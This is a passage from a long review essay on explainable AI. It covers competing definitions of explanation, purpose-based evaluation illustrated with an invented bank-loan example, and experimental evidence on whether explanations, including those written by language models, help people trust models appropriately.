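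Another objection, from *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), is that the symmetry framework does not specify how breaking a symmetry leads to concrete failures in existing methods. The paper also warns of a streetlight effect, since researchers who favour symmetries that people can interpret may search only where it is easy to look. The conditions are demanding. Barbiero and colleagues themselves say that these conditions disqualify ordinary feature attribution, including LIME and SHAP, and sparse autoencoders.

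### What practitioners want

The disqualified methods include those practitioners use most. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language software, about two-thirds of them in industry. All 15 used LIME, SHAP or a similar method, and 11 found their methods insufficient for their goals.

Seven of the 15 used "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, while the others distinguished them. Still, ten associated explainability with the reasons for a model's output, and ten associated interpretability with a model's inner workings. Academics used the terms less consistently than practitioners did.

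Most interviewees thought common definitions were important. They expected these definitions to help newcomers and make the methods easier to adopt, and one said a definition would help developers of consumer products know they were building them "the right way". Interviewees also complained about ambiguous terms, a lack of benchmarks and the difficulty of working out what regulations such as the EU AI Act require.

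The industry interviewees also asked for benchmarks specific to each task and domain, and for explanations tailored to each kind of user. They seem to want a shared vocabulary and tests that vary by task, rather than one strict definition. The sample is small, and Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts to get it, so those who agreed to talk may care more about definitions than their peers do.

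Researchers may be close to a shared vocabulary. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 papers containing user studies and compared how they defined "explanation", "explainability" and "explainable AI". Definitions of all three terms frequently used the words "system", "decision", "model", "user" and "understand". Their other words varied more, with definitions of explainable AI often mentioning transparency and trust, and definitions of explanation more likely to mention justifications and causes.

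### Three jobs for a definition

People expect a definition of explanation to serve different purposes. It might establish what is under discussion, provide a test that separates correct explanations from incorrect ones, or rank methods so that a bank, for example, knows which to use.

NIST's broad definition settles only what the topic is. It covers both the list of weights and the false letter, which helps because a regulator has to be able to treat the letter as an explanation in order to object that it is a false one. Similarly, a drug that doesn't work is still a drug, and people run clinical trials to find out whether it works. A law or standard can define the term broadly and put its demands in separate clauses, as Phillips and colleagues do with accuracy. A broad definition would therefore give standards and laws the fixed term they need, but it would not make the two teams' results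 comparable or stop a company from calling its false letter an explanation.

The broad definition leaves out what makes an explanation correct, so a test has to specify this. Inference equivariance comes closest, but applying it requires first choosing a user and a translation. One test is also unlikely to suit every use. Sheh and Monteath suggest that when a service robot surprises someone, a plausible explanation that the person will accept may be better than the true one, but that people need the real reason in a forensic investigation. Even if we reject convenient falsehoods from robots, we can agree that the investigator needs far more detail than the robot's user. A test strict enough for the investigator would fail explanations that serve the user well.

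Even if we could measure accuracy and ease of understanding perfectly, ranking methods would require deciding how much of one to give up for the other. A bank would face this decision in choosing between a full list of 500 weights and a summary of the five largest. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that a more detailed explanation may be more accurate but less useful to some audiences. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero and colleagues measure how badly a model violates each condition. But if one model has clearer concepts and another has a simpler structure, these measures do not determine which is more interpretable overall. Someone has to decide how much each condition matters, and an auditor may well decide differently from a refused applicant.

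## The case for defining the problem by its purpose

Under Barbiero and colleagues' definition, we can't tell whether a lending model is interpretable until someone describes its user. Other writers start from that dependence and think explanation needs no universal definition, because each use of an explanation has its own test of success. For a developer trying to find a bug, a good explanation is one that helps find it.

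Grote reasons this way about medicine. Most clinicians could not explain how an ultrasound scanner works, and researchers often do not fully understand how a drug works, yet doctors use both effectively. Opacity is a problem only when it gets in the way of a goal, so Grote begins by naming the goals and the people who have them. Sometimes the person does not need an explanation of the output at all. Grote would have clinicians tell patients in general terms what a model does, because interpreting charts and statistical summaries would burden patients too much.

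### Incomplete goals and three kinds of test

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that people need an explanation when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. For example, a clinical system may aim to control cholesterol but ignore whether patients will keep to the treatment. People accept automatic postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance without an explanation, either because mistakes have minor consequences or because long experience has shown that the system works. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is, but nobody can calculate how far "predict repayment" falls short of "lend fairly", because nobody has fully defined fair lending.

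Lipton had made a similar observation about training objectives. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a scheme for testing explanations, with three levels:

- In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. If an explanation is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, researchers give it to doctors and see whether their diagnoses improve. The comparison should include explanations that people wrote.
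- In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simpler task. They might see an explanation and an input and try to predict the model's output, or say what would have to change to alter it. Such experiments are cheaper and suit more general claims.
- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers measure a formal stand-in for quality, such as the number of rules in a list. This makes most sense after experiments with people have shown that the stand-in is a good one.

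Doshi-Velez and Kim ask researchers to match the evaluation to the claim. For example, counting the rules in a rule list shows only that the list is short, so a team that claims the list helps loan officers has to test it with loan officers.

A test of this kind can catch the bank's false letter, which blamed a refusal on low income when the postcode had caused it. But the result depends on whose purpose the test uses. The letter fails if its purpose is to help the applicant get a loan next time. If the bank sent it to reduce complaints, as it may have, the letter could work very well.

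### Different people, different questions

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that researchers should aim at understanding. Philosophers of science have usually required explanations to be true, and Páez thinks that true causal explanations of an opaque model's decisions are impossible. Understanding is less demanding. A subway map distorts the distances between stations, but passengers can use it because it has the right lines, stations and intersections. Similarly, a simple approximation of a lending model can be accurate enough for a given purpose. The false letter does not qualify, since it omits the one fact that decided the case.

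Páez holds that a good approximation must fit the original model, come with information about its limits, and be comprehensible to its intended users. These users differ in expertise and available time, so no single strategy will suit them all. Páez complains that researchers had neglected time entirely. None of the many methods in a major 2018 survey came with a real experiment on how long people need to understand its output.

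Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, works out the differences between users for a loan system much like the bank's. A system is opaque only in relation to a particular person, who lacks the knowledge that their role requires. Zednik sorts that knowledge by four questions, borrowed from David Marr's account of explanation in cognitive science:

- A bank teller needs to know what the system does, including that it expects dates of birth with the year first.
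- Applicants, examiners and the staff who decide on loans want to know why it does it. Their answers lie in facts about the world, such as what an output of 0.794 implies about the risk of lending to someone.
- Developers need to know how it works, so that they can change it.
- Where the computation happens matters to engineers who maintain special hardware, and sometimes to customers whose data may end up under another country's laws.

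The "how" question also gives a reason to doubt that causal explanations are as hopeless as Páez believes. Zednik describes an experiment on networks that generate pictures of churches. Researchers found the units associated with trees, and when they switched these off, the trees disappeared from the pictures. The experiment gave them causal knowledge about an opaque model, though nowhere near a full account of any one picture.

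Zednik concludes that there are "many Black Box Problems", but the four questions do not separate all of them. The applicant and the examiner both ask why, though the applicant is asking about one refusal and the examiner about a pattern in thousands of decisions.

In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) make the same argument to their colleagues. They describe a typical paper that calls models black boxes, mentions trust or transparency, presents some theorems and attractive pictures, and then outperforms other methods on a benchmark it introduced. They think every method should serve at least one purpose, though not necessarily all purposes or only one, and that its inventors should show how it does so. They argue that only a purpose connects a method to the real world as long as the field has no accepted definition of explanation. In their view, researchers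 who can't think of anyone their method would help should discard it.

They also show that one applicant can have conflicting purposes. Suppose the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had been ten years younger. This fact is useless for recourse, because nobody can become younger, but it may be the most useful fact for contesting the decision, since it suggests age discrimination. A counterfactual explanation should therefore leave out age when the applicant wants recourse, but may include it when the applicant wants to contest the decision.

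Designing an evaluation takes further work even after the purpose is fixed, though Freiesleben and König say that the evaluation then "follows naturally". If the purpose is to help developers debug, someone still has to decide which developers, which bugs and how much time they get.

### Six steps

Haufe and colleagues set out that work as a procedure. At present, they complain, researchers tend to design an algorithm first and then look for datasets on which it seems useful. Any success may be a coincidence, because the same people choose which experiments to run and report. They propose this order instead:

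1. Find out what information the users and other affected people need, through interviews, questionnaires and panels from several disciplines.
2. Translate each need into a formal problem with stated requirements.
3. Design a method that solves the problem.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the method meets the requirements.
5. Test it on data for which the correct explanation is known.
6. Improve secondary qualities, such as robustness, fairness and how well the method conveys its own uncertainty.

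Recourse is more formally defined than most purposes. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and others that states it as the optimisation problem of finding the smallest set of actions that changes the model's output, given a causal model of how one action affects other features. For instance, if the applicant takes a better-paid job in another city, their postcode changes too.

For the fifth step, researchers can build data with a known answer. In one benchmark they added artificial lesions to real brain scans, so they knew which parts of each image a correct explanation should highlight. Haufe and colleagues prefer this to relying on expert opinion, because an expert may reject a correct explanation that reveals an unfamiliar pattern. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard experiments with real users as the strongest evidence. Specifying the method's purpose mostly resolves this disagreement. Artificial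 lesions are a better test than doctors' opinions for a method meant to find lesions, but if the method is meant to improve diagnosis, researchers have to measure doctors' diagnoses rather than whether they liked the explanations.

The second step is the hardest to check. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that no formal method can establish whether a formal problem captures what people wanted, so they recommend that teams from several disciplines and professions seek consensus on whether it does.

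### The triple

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a general form for these formal problems. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations, and a standard analysis of its brain scans appeared to find responses to emotion. The paper treats an explanation as a simpler model that stands in for the real one when people want answers to certain questions. Three choices, written (μ, E, D), specify an interpretability task:

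- μ is a collection of questions about the model, called queries, with a weight for each. They can concern what the model does, or what it would do if someone changed an input or an internal part.
- E is the set of admissible explanations, such as all lists of up to five rules.
- D is the error measure. It gives the cost of one answer when the true answer is another.

These correspond to the question, the admissible answers and the criterion of a well-defined problem. Together they give every explanation e a score, called its risk:

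L(e) = 𝔼<sub>q∼μ</sub> [ D(true answer to q, e's answer to q) ]

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over queries q, weighted by μ, so risk is the average error. The best explanation is the member of E with the lowest risk. If its risk is still high, no explanation in E answers the queries well.

*Dead Salmons* leaves researchers free to choose the triple, since no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose. Once they have chosen, explanation becomes an "objective inference problem". The true answers depend on the model, and the weights and error measure are already fixed, so each explanation has a definite risk. Pollsters similarly choose what to ask and whom to count as a voter, but the share who say yes depends on the voters. Researchers can usually check only a sample of queries, so they have to estimate the risk and report how uncertain the estimate is. Several incompatible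 explanations may also tie for the lowest risk, in which case the task has no unique answer.

### The loan question, three times

Here is one reasonable triple for each of the three people who asked about the refused loan.

| | Queries (μ) | Admissible explanations (E) | Error (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Would the model approve this applicant after a given change? One query for each change the applicant could realistically make. | One-line rules that state a target | 3 for a false promise of approval, 1 for a missed route to approval, 0 for a correct answer |
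| Developer | Does altering this column alone ever alter the output? One query for each column. | Lists of the columns that the model uses | 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct one |
| Regulator | Among applicants with similar finances, how far apart are two groups' approval rates? One query for each income band. | One figure for each band | Distance between the stated and the true figure, in percentage points |

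The applicant earns £30,000 and has a card debt. In this example, four changes are realistic and get equal weight, and the bank is willing to send one of three rules: "earn £45,000", "earn £40,000" or "clear the card debt". The comparison below shows the model's actual decisions and what someone who believed each rule would expect.

| Change | Model's decision | "Earn £45,000" | "Earn £40,000" | "Clear the card debt" |
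|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn £40,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| Earn £45,000 | Approve | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| Clear the debt | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| Earn £40,000 and clear the debt | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Approve |

The first rule misses one route to approval, so its risk is 1/4. The second also has one error, but it wrongly predicts approval, so its risk is 3/4. The third has both errors, so its risk is 1. The bank should send the first rule. If D only counted errors, the first two rules would tie, although the second would lead the applicant to reapply and be refused again. If E included two-part rules, the bank could send "earn £45,000, or earn £40,000 and clear the debt", which has a risk of zero.

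If the applicant wanted to contest the decision instead, μ would have to include changes in age. No version of this task measures whether the applicant understands the rule. *Dead Salmons* excludes studies of what people understand, so the bank would also need one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's experiments.

**The developer** wants to find columns to remove, either because the model doesn't use them or because they are spurious. Suppose the data has 500 columns and one of them is a customer number that the model has learned to rely on. A list of used columns that is wrong only about the customer number has a risk of 1/500, which looks almost perfect even though the list omits the column the developer needed to see. The developer can correct for this by penalizing the omission of a used column much more than the inclusion of an unused one.

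A correct list shows that the model uses the customer number, but not whether the number is spurious. Perhaps the bank gave low numbers to its oldest and most loyal customers, so the number predicts repayment in past records but not among new applicants. To find out, the developer has to compare old loans with recent ones. *Dead Salmons* builds its queries from a network and its inputs, so the developer must add repayment records before asking whether the number is spurious. Haufe and colleagues argue more generally that people often need to know about the data and how the model interacts with it, while most attribution methods address only the model.

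**The regulator** wants to know whether race affects decisions. The triple in the table compares approval rates between racial groups among people with similar finances. Changing only the applicant's race would not be enough, because a model that never receives race would give the same output even if postcodes act as a proxy. If the gap between two racial groups is 2 percentage points in both the low and middle income bands and 14 points in the high band, an explanation that gives all three figures has a risk of zero.

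If E allowed only one figure for the whole bank, the best answer would be 2 points, because no other number has a smaller average distance from 2, 2 and 14. The regulator would then not learn of the 14-point gap. If error were measured by squared distance instead, the best single figure would be 6. Both answers are objectively correct for their triples, so a bank that gets to choose the triple can make its gap look smaller.

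None of the three answers can replace another. The applicant's rule and the developer's list contain no approval rates, and the regulator's three figures do not show which column causes the gap. Giving everyone the complete model would not solve this, because the applicant cannot read it and it lacks the repayment records the developer needs. The bank could print all three answers in one document, but checking it would still take three different tests.

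### One vague word or many private ones

A sceptic may object that this replaces one vague term with many definitions, since each team can choose a triple that favours its own method and call the result an explanation. Páez warns that the term loses all definite meaning if it covers whatever makes a model easier to understand, and criticises purely pragmatic philosophical theories of explanation for lacking objectivity. Freiesleben and König see the problem in practice when researchers formally define some property, optimise their method for it, and then compare it with methods that other people designed for other uses. They consider such benchmarks little more than advertising.

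*Dead Salmons* concedes that its framework does not stop people from choosing a triple to favour a particular explanation. It only requires them to report the choice, but that is still valuable. A regulator who reads that the bank allowed itself a single figure can demand one for each income band, but would have nothing specific to dispute if the bank merely called its model "interpretable". A written triple is narrow, but anyone can check, reuse or reject it.

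But disclosing a choice does not make it a good one. The consensus that Haufe and colleagues recommend depends on who takes part, and a panel of bank staff with no applicants might well settle on reducing complaints.

Thousands of narrow formulations could also leave researchers unable to learn from each other. Anticipating this, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and entries showing how well each method served each task. They hypothesised that a few underlying factors would explain most of the entries, such as whether the user needs to understand one decision or the whole model, how much time they have, and how expert they are. For example, preventing medical errors at the bedside and spotting abusive posts on social media both require a quick decision about a single case, so a method that works for one might work for the other.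 *Explanation from Specification* (2020) builds on this idea by making the discovery of such factors a separate task that guides the design of algorithms.

If the hypothesis is right, the field needs a manageable number of formulations. Filling in the whole table would take a lot of resources because each entry requires an experiment in a real application, but Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest testing the proposed factors by giving people simulated tasks, which would take far fewer. *Dead Salmons* describes seven existing families of methods, including feature attribution, as triples, so researchers can see whether two methods give conflicting answers to the same queries or answer different ones. The triples give researchers a common form for stating problems, much as Barbiero and colleagues' definition does, while the content still varies with the purpose.

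The purpose-based view also contains a tension. Doshi-Velez and Kim think that people need explanations where they cannot fully state what they want, but the triple requires them to state it. Once the regulator has specified the gap in approval rates as the quantity of interest, a statistician can measure it without examining the model's internals, and the word "explanation" adds little. Krishnan would welcome that result, but people do not always know what to look for. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention gender bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. Nobody intended that bias, and it became apparent only afterwards. *Dead Salmons* sets aside exploratory work of this kind because it is meant to generate hypotheses, not test them.

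A broad enough query can still reveal unexpected problems. The developer's triple covers every column, so it would expose the customer number even if nobody had suspected it. But it would not reveal a bias that arises only when the model combines three columns that each look harmless, because the developer would see only three ordinary names on a list.

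## What trust demands of an explanation

Researchers often say that the purpose of an explanation is trust, but this does not yet give them a well-defined problem, because people use "trust" to mean a feeling, a way of behaving or a well-founded judgement. An explanation can produce the feeling without the judgement, as the bank's false letter would if the applicant believed it.

### Confidence, reliance and warranted trust

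Suppose a loan officer sees a model's recommendation on each application and then makes the final decision. A questionnaire can measure how confident the officer feels in the model. Researchers usually measure how much the officer relies on it by counting how often the final decision matches the recommendation. Neither measure shows whether that confidence or reliance is warranted.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define trust in a way that answers this last question. A person trusts a model if they believe it will keep to some "contract" and accept the risk that it won't. The contract might be that the model's predictions are correct, or that it does not discriminate by race. The officer can trust the model to keep one contract and not the other, so the question "do you trust this model?" is incomplete unless it specifies the contract.

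A model is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep that contract, and trust in the model is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes that trust. For example, a large budget may give a model both accurate predictions and an attractive interface. An officer who trusts the model because of the interface would trust it just as much if its predictions became inaccurate, so that trust is unwarranted even if the model never fails. Jacovi and colleagues therefore propose measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted. Distrust can be warranted in the same way, and Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful when it leads someone to distrust a bad model.

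Warranted trust can be intrinsic or extrinsic. It is intrinsic if the person follows the model's actual reasoning and finds that it matches their idea of good reasoning, and extrinsic if it comes from the model's behaviour, such as its test results. A simple model does not guarantee intrinsic trust, since someone who doesn't know how to assess credit can read a small decision tree for credit decisions and still be unable to tell whether it is a good one.

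### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

In the loan officer's case, we can now state a well-defined problem. We want to find which of the explanations the bank could display best helps the officer accept the model's correct recommendations and reject its wrong ones. To compare explanations, we need to measure both the share of correct recommendations that the officer accepts and the share of wrong ones that the officer accepts.

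In an invented example with 100 loan applications, each recommendation is either to lend or to refuse, so an officer who overrules a wrong recommendation makes the right decision.

| What the officer sees or does | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Right decisions if the model is right on 50 | Right decisions if the model is right on 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 40% | 60 | 60 |
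| Persuasive explanation | 80% | 60% | 60 | 72 |
| Informative explanation | 90% | 20% | 85 | 88 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 50 | 80 |

The persuasive explanation raises both acceptance rates by 20 percentage points. If the model is right on half the applications, the officer's score doesn't change, because the officer accepts ten more correct recommendations and ten more wrong ones. If the model is right on 80 of the 100 applications, the explanation raises the officer's score from 60 to 72, but telling the officer to accept every recommendation would raise it to 80.

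Researchers have made this mistake with real data. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviews earlier experiments in which explanations seemed to improve people's decisions. In every one, the AI alone would have done better than the people it was helping. In a study of fake hotel reviews, people classified 51% of the reviews correctly without help and 75% with it, while the AI classified 87% correctly.

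### Explaining each recommendation

Bansal and colleagues therefore ran experiments with an AI about as accurate as the participants, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that LIME identified as influential. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person.

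On the beer reviews, participants working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Participants who saw the AI's recommendations and confidence did better than either, at 89%. Adding highlighted words as an explanation gave 88%, a difference that could easily be chance, and explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either.

The totals combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much like the persuasive explanation in the table. On the book reviews, however, explanations helped people when the AI was wrong. People found most of its mistakes on those reviews easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to discount the AI's advice.

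They also tried explaining the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its doubtful recommendations less often, but their decisions were no more accurate overall. Doubting the AI helped only if people could work out the right answer themselves.

### Showing people the whole model

Buijsman answers results like these by saying that the explanations failed to produce understanding. That answer does not apply to the experiments that Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) report in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*.

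The researchers asked 3,800 people, over four experiments, to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its weights or had a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments and, after rounding, the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were clearly better at predicting its outputs. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box, although on ordinary apartments everyone would have done better simply to follow the model. In the first experiment they also reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, without relying on it any more. (That difference in confidence did not reappear in the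 second experiment.)

The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Since the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, its prediction was far too high. People who could see that weight corrected the prediction less than people who could not, probably because the extra information distracted them from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment the researchers added a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

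So people can understand a model well enough to predict its outputs and still fail to notice when it is wrong. To catch the bathroom error, participants had to know something about apartments and think of it at the right moment. They were lay people, and an estate agent might have used the weights better.

### Pooling the studies

Several teams have combined many such experiments. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, analysed 90 studies and found a weak correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which means that one accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. Most of the studies measured trust by questionnaire and the rest by methods such as interviews, so the result mainly concerns how people feel. The same result could occur if explanations raised confidence in good and bad models alike.

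Two meta-analyses by one team measure performance instead. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Adding AI explanations made no significant difference.

It did matter whether people or the AI were better at the task. In experiments on fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When the same researchers used photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. If so, explanations may do little to help the people who most need help deciding when to trust a model.

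The same team's newest analysis covers only generative AI, such as chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies, and obtained 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. This time, however, the gain over working alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation.

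That may mean language models write better explanations than LIME does. But a merely persuasive explanation would produce the same result whenever the AI is more accurate than the person, as the last column of the invented example shows. The analysis also compares experiments that differ in many ways besides their explanations, and its authors warn against treating the association as causal.

### Explanations written by language models

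A language model can produce a fluent justification for any answer, including a wrong one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how this affects people's trust, using hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four of which were wrong. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers.

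| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

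Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their own figures do not support this. The full reasoning widened the gap between acceptance of correct and wrong answers as much as the two-sided arguments did, by raising acceptance of correct answers while leaving acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Each percentage also comes from only about 100 judgements. By a rough calculation, chance could make two of these gaps differ by almost 20 points, so the study cannot show that any of the explanations helped. The two-sided arguments look promising mainly because acceptance of wrong answers was lowest in that group.

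Participants said the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases when they saw a one-sided argument, but in only 56.5% when they saw the full reasoning. Yet a different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, and it had access to DeepSeek R1's answer but not to how R1 reached it. A company that chose its explanations by asking customers which ones helped them understand would have picked the one-sided arguments.

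In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested explanations together with links to sources. They first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong 13 times, and people accepted it in nine of those cases. Over the whole study, people answered correctly 11 times despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source.

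The team then ran a large experiment with factual questions that most people could not answer from memory. A fictional assistant gave answers, half of them wrong, with or without an explanation and with or without sources. *PaperTrail* (2026), a study of a tool for checking AI answers about research papers, summarizes the experiment as finding that explanations tended to increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on an explanation when they noticed that it contradicted itself.

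Making people more cautious about a model's answers is easier than helping them tell which ones to trust. *PaperTrail* describes experiments in which researchers marked the words for which a model's uncertainty was high, or withheld the model's direct answer. People followed fewer wrong answers as a result, but they often took longer and did not reliably get better at deciding when to rely on the model.

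One older type of explanation, showing people similar examples, has done better. According to *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), Chen and colleagues gave non-experts a model's advice on two tasks, one using tables of personal data and the other using text. Similar examples improved overall performance, perhaps because people could compare them with the case in front of them and judge for themselves. Highlighting the important features did not improve overall performance on either task.

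### Trusting what nobody explains

If explanations rarely help people decide when to trust a model, perhaps trust should rest on something else. Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Heart patients often check their pulse after getting a pacemaker but gradually learn to trust the device, and doctors use electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work.

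Shen's argument, like that of Jacovi and colleagues, starts from a contract that specifies the cases the model will face, the task, and what counts as success. Anyone who can run the model on such cases as often as they like can measure whether it succeeds without seeing inside it, so interpretability is not necessary for trust. It is also not sufficient for trust in anything complicated. Programmers test programs even though they can read every line, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned readers about a piece of code that he had proved correct but never tried.

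The devices show only that their users can do without an explanation. A patient may not know how a pacemaker works, but the engineers who designed it do, and the patient benefits from their knowledge. Drugs, which Grote also mentions, are a better comparison. As Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) report in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and it is still unclear why lithium stabilises mood. Trials and long experience gave doctors good reason to trust both drugs.

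Testing can also show which kinds of cases a model gets right, as well as its average accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a model with no better than chance accuracy overall may still be useful to someone who knows which cases it gets right. They say an explanation could reveal those cases, but a bank could also find them by scoring the model separately for each type of applicant.

The usual reply is that a track record is weak evidence of how a model will perform under new conditions. Shen accepts that good results at one hospital support conclusions only about that hospital's patients, and treats performance under changed conditions as a matter of robustness. Shen also concedes that interpretability helps when test cases are scarce or when, as Doshi-Velez and Kim stressed, people cannot yet say exactly what they want from a model.

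Interpretability can justify distrust of a model much more easily than trust. One image classifier recognised chocolate sauce partly by the presence of a spoon. Anyone who learns this can predict, without testing more photographs, that the classifier will miss chocolate sauce when there is no spoon. Finding a dozen sensible features would not show that the classifier was reliable, because it might also use a misleading one that nobody had found.

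### The defence from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argues that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate medical models is a "lethal prejudice", because patients may die from the errors. Hatherley and colleagues reply that preferring accuracy can also be lethal.

They argue that doctors may refuse to use a system they do not understand, and that even an accurate system saves no lives if nobody uses it. People sometimes reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would bring better results, and they are more likely to do so when the algorithm seems opaque. This is a sound reason to care about how doctors feel, but getting them to rely on a system more helps patients only if the system is good. An explanation that persuades doctors to use an accurate model might also persuade them to use a poor one.

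Hatherley and colleagues' better argument is that a diagnosis helps a patient only through what the doctor does with it, so a less accurate model that doctors interpret well might do more good than a more accurate one that they misread. They do not expect post-hoc methods to help much with this. If a system highlights part of a breast scan and labels the patient high-risk, it gives a doctor who disagrees little reason to change their mind. They also cite Rudin's view that interpretable models can often be as accurate as black boxes, in which case using them would not reduce accuracy.

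London's critics are right that comparing accuracy scores can't settle the matter. But they offer no trial in which patients did better with the more interpretable system, and the apartment experiments give some reason to doubt that they would, since people there understood the simpler model better but did no better as a result. Finding out whether doctors would benefit calls for an experiment in which doctors make real diagnoses.

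### Claims that name a person and a task

"Explanations build trust" is too vague to test, and the versions that evidence supports are narrow. Showing lay people similar examples improved their decisions on two tasks. Links to sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers to factual questions. A note about an odd layout helped people correct a pricing model's mistake when they could see the model's weights. In each case, the display gave people something to check the output against, or a reason to check it, rather than an account of how the model produced it.

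Developers and auditors can instead claim that looking inside a model helps them find reasons to distrust it. The experiments on acceptance rates are not evidence against this, because they tested people deciding single cases rather than experts searching a model for faults. For example, a developer might find that the lending model depends on a customer number, which no loan officer could have noticed from one application.

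The bank might help the officer more by reporting how often the model has been right about similar applicants and by flagging unusual applications. It could test this approach against an explanation by comparing the two acceptance rates, but the result would hold only for that model and those officers. If the bank later installed a model that was right 99% of the time, an officer who overruled it in 5% of cases would usually be wrong to do so, however good the explanation.

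## What robustness demands

Loan officers learn when to rely on one model under one set of conditions, and that knowledge may be out of date if a recession changes how borrowers behave or the bank retrains the model. People therefore ask for robustness in both the model and its explanations. The model should keep working when its inputs or conditions change, and an explanation should stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. A method can meet one of these demands and fail the other.

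### A test for each

For small changes to one input, *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) defines prediction robustness as the model giving the same label to every input within a fixed distance of the original. If f(x) is the label for input x and r is the distance, the test is

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made a neural network misclassify images by changing them in ways a person could hardly see. For bigger changes, such as a move to another hospital, the obvious test is to compare the model's error rates on data from the old and new settings.

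A test of the explanation looks similar but measures something else. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the explanation E that a small change to the input can cause:

max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

A linear regression passes this test perfectly if its weights serve as the explanation, because the weights are the same for every applicant. Its predictions may still become much less accurate in a recession.

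### Catching a spurious feature

Explanations are supposed to make models more robust by exposing spurious features, which predict the target in the training data but not where people will use the model. The developer sees such a feature in an explanation, recognises that it is spurious, and retrains the model without it.

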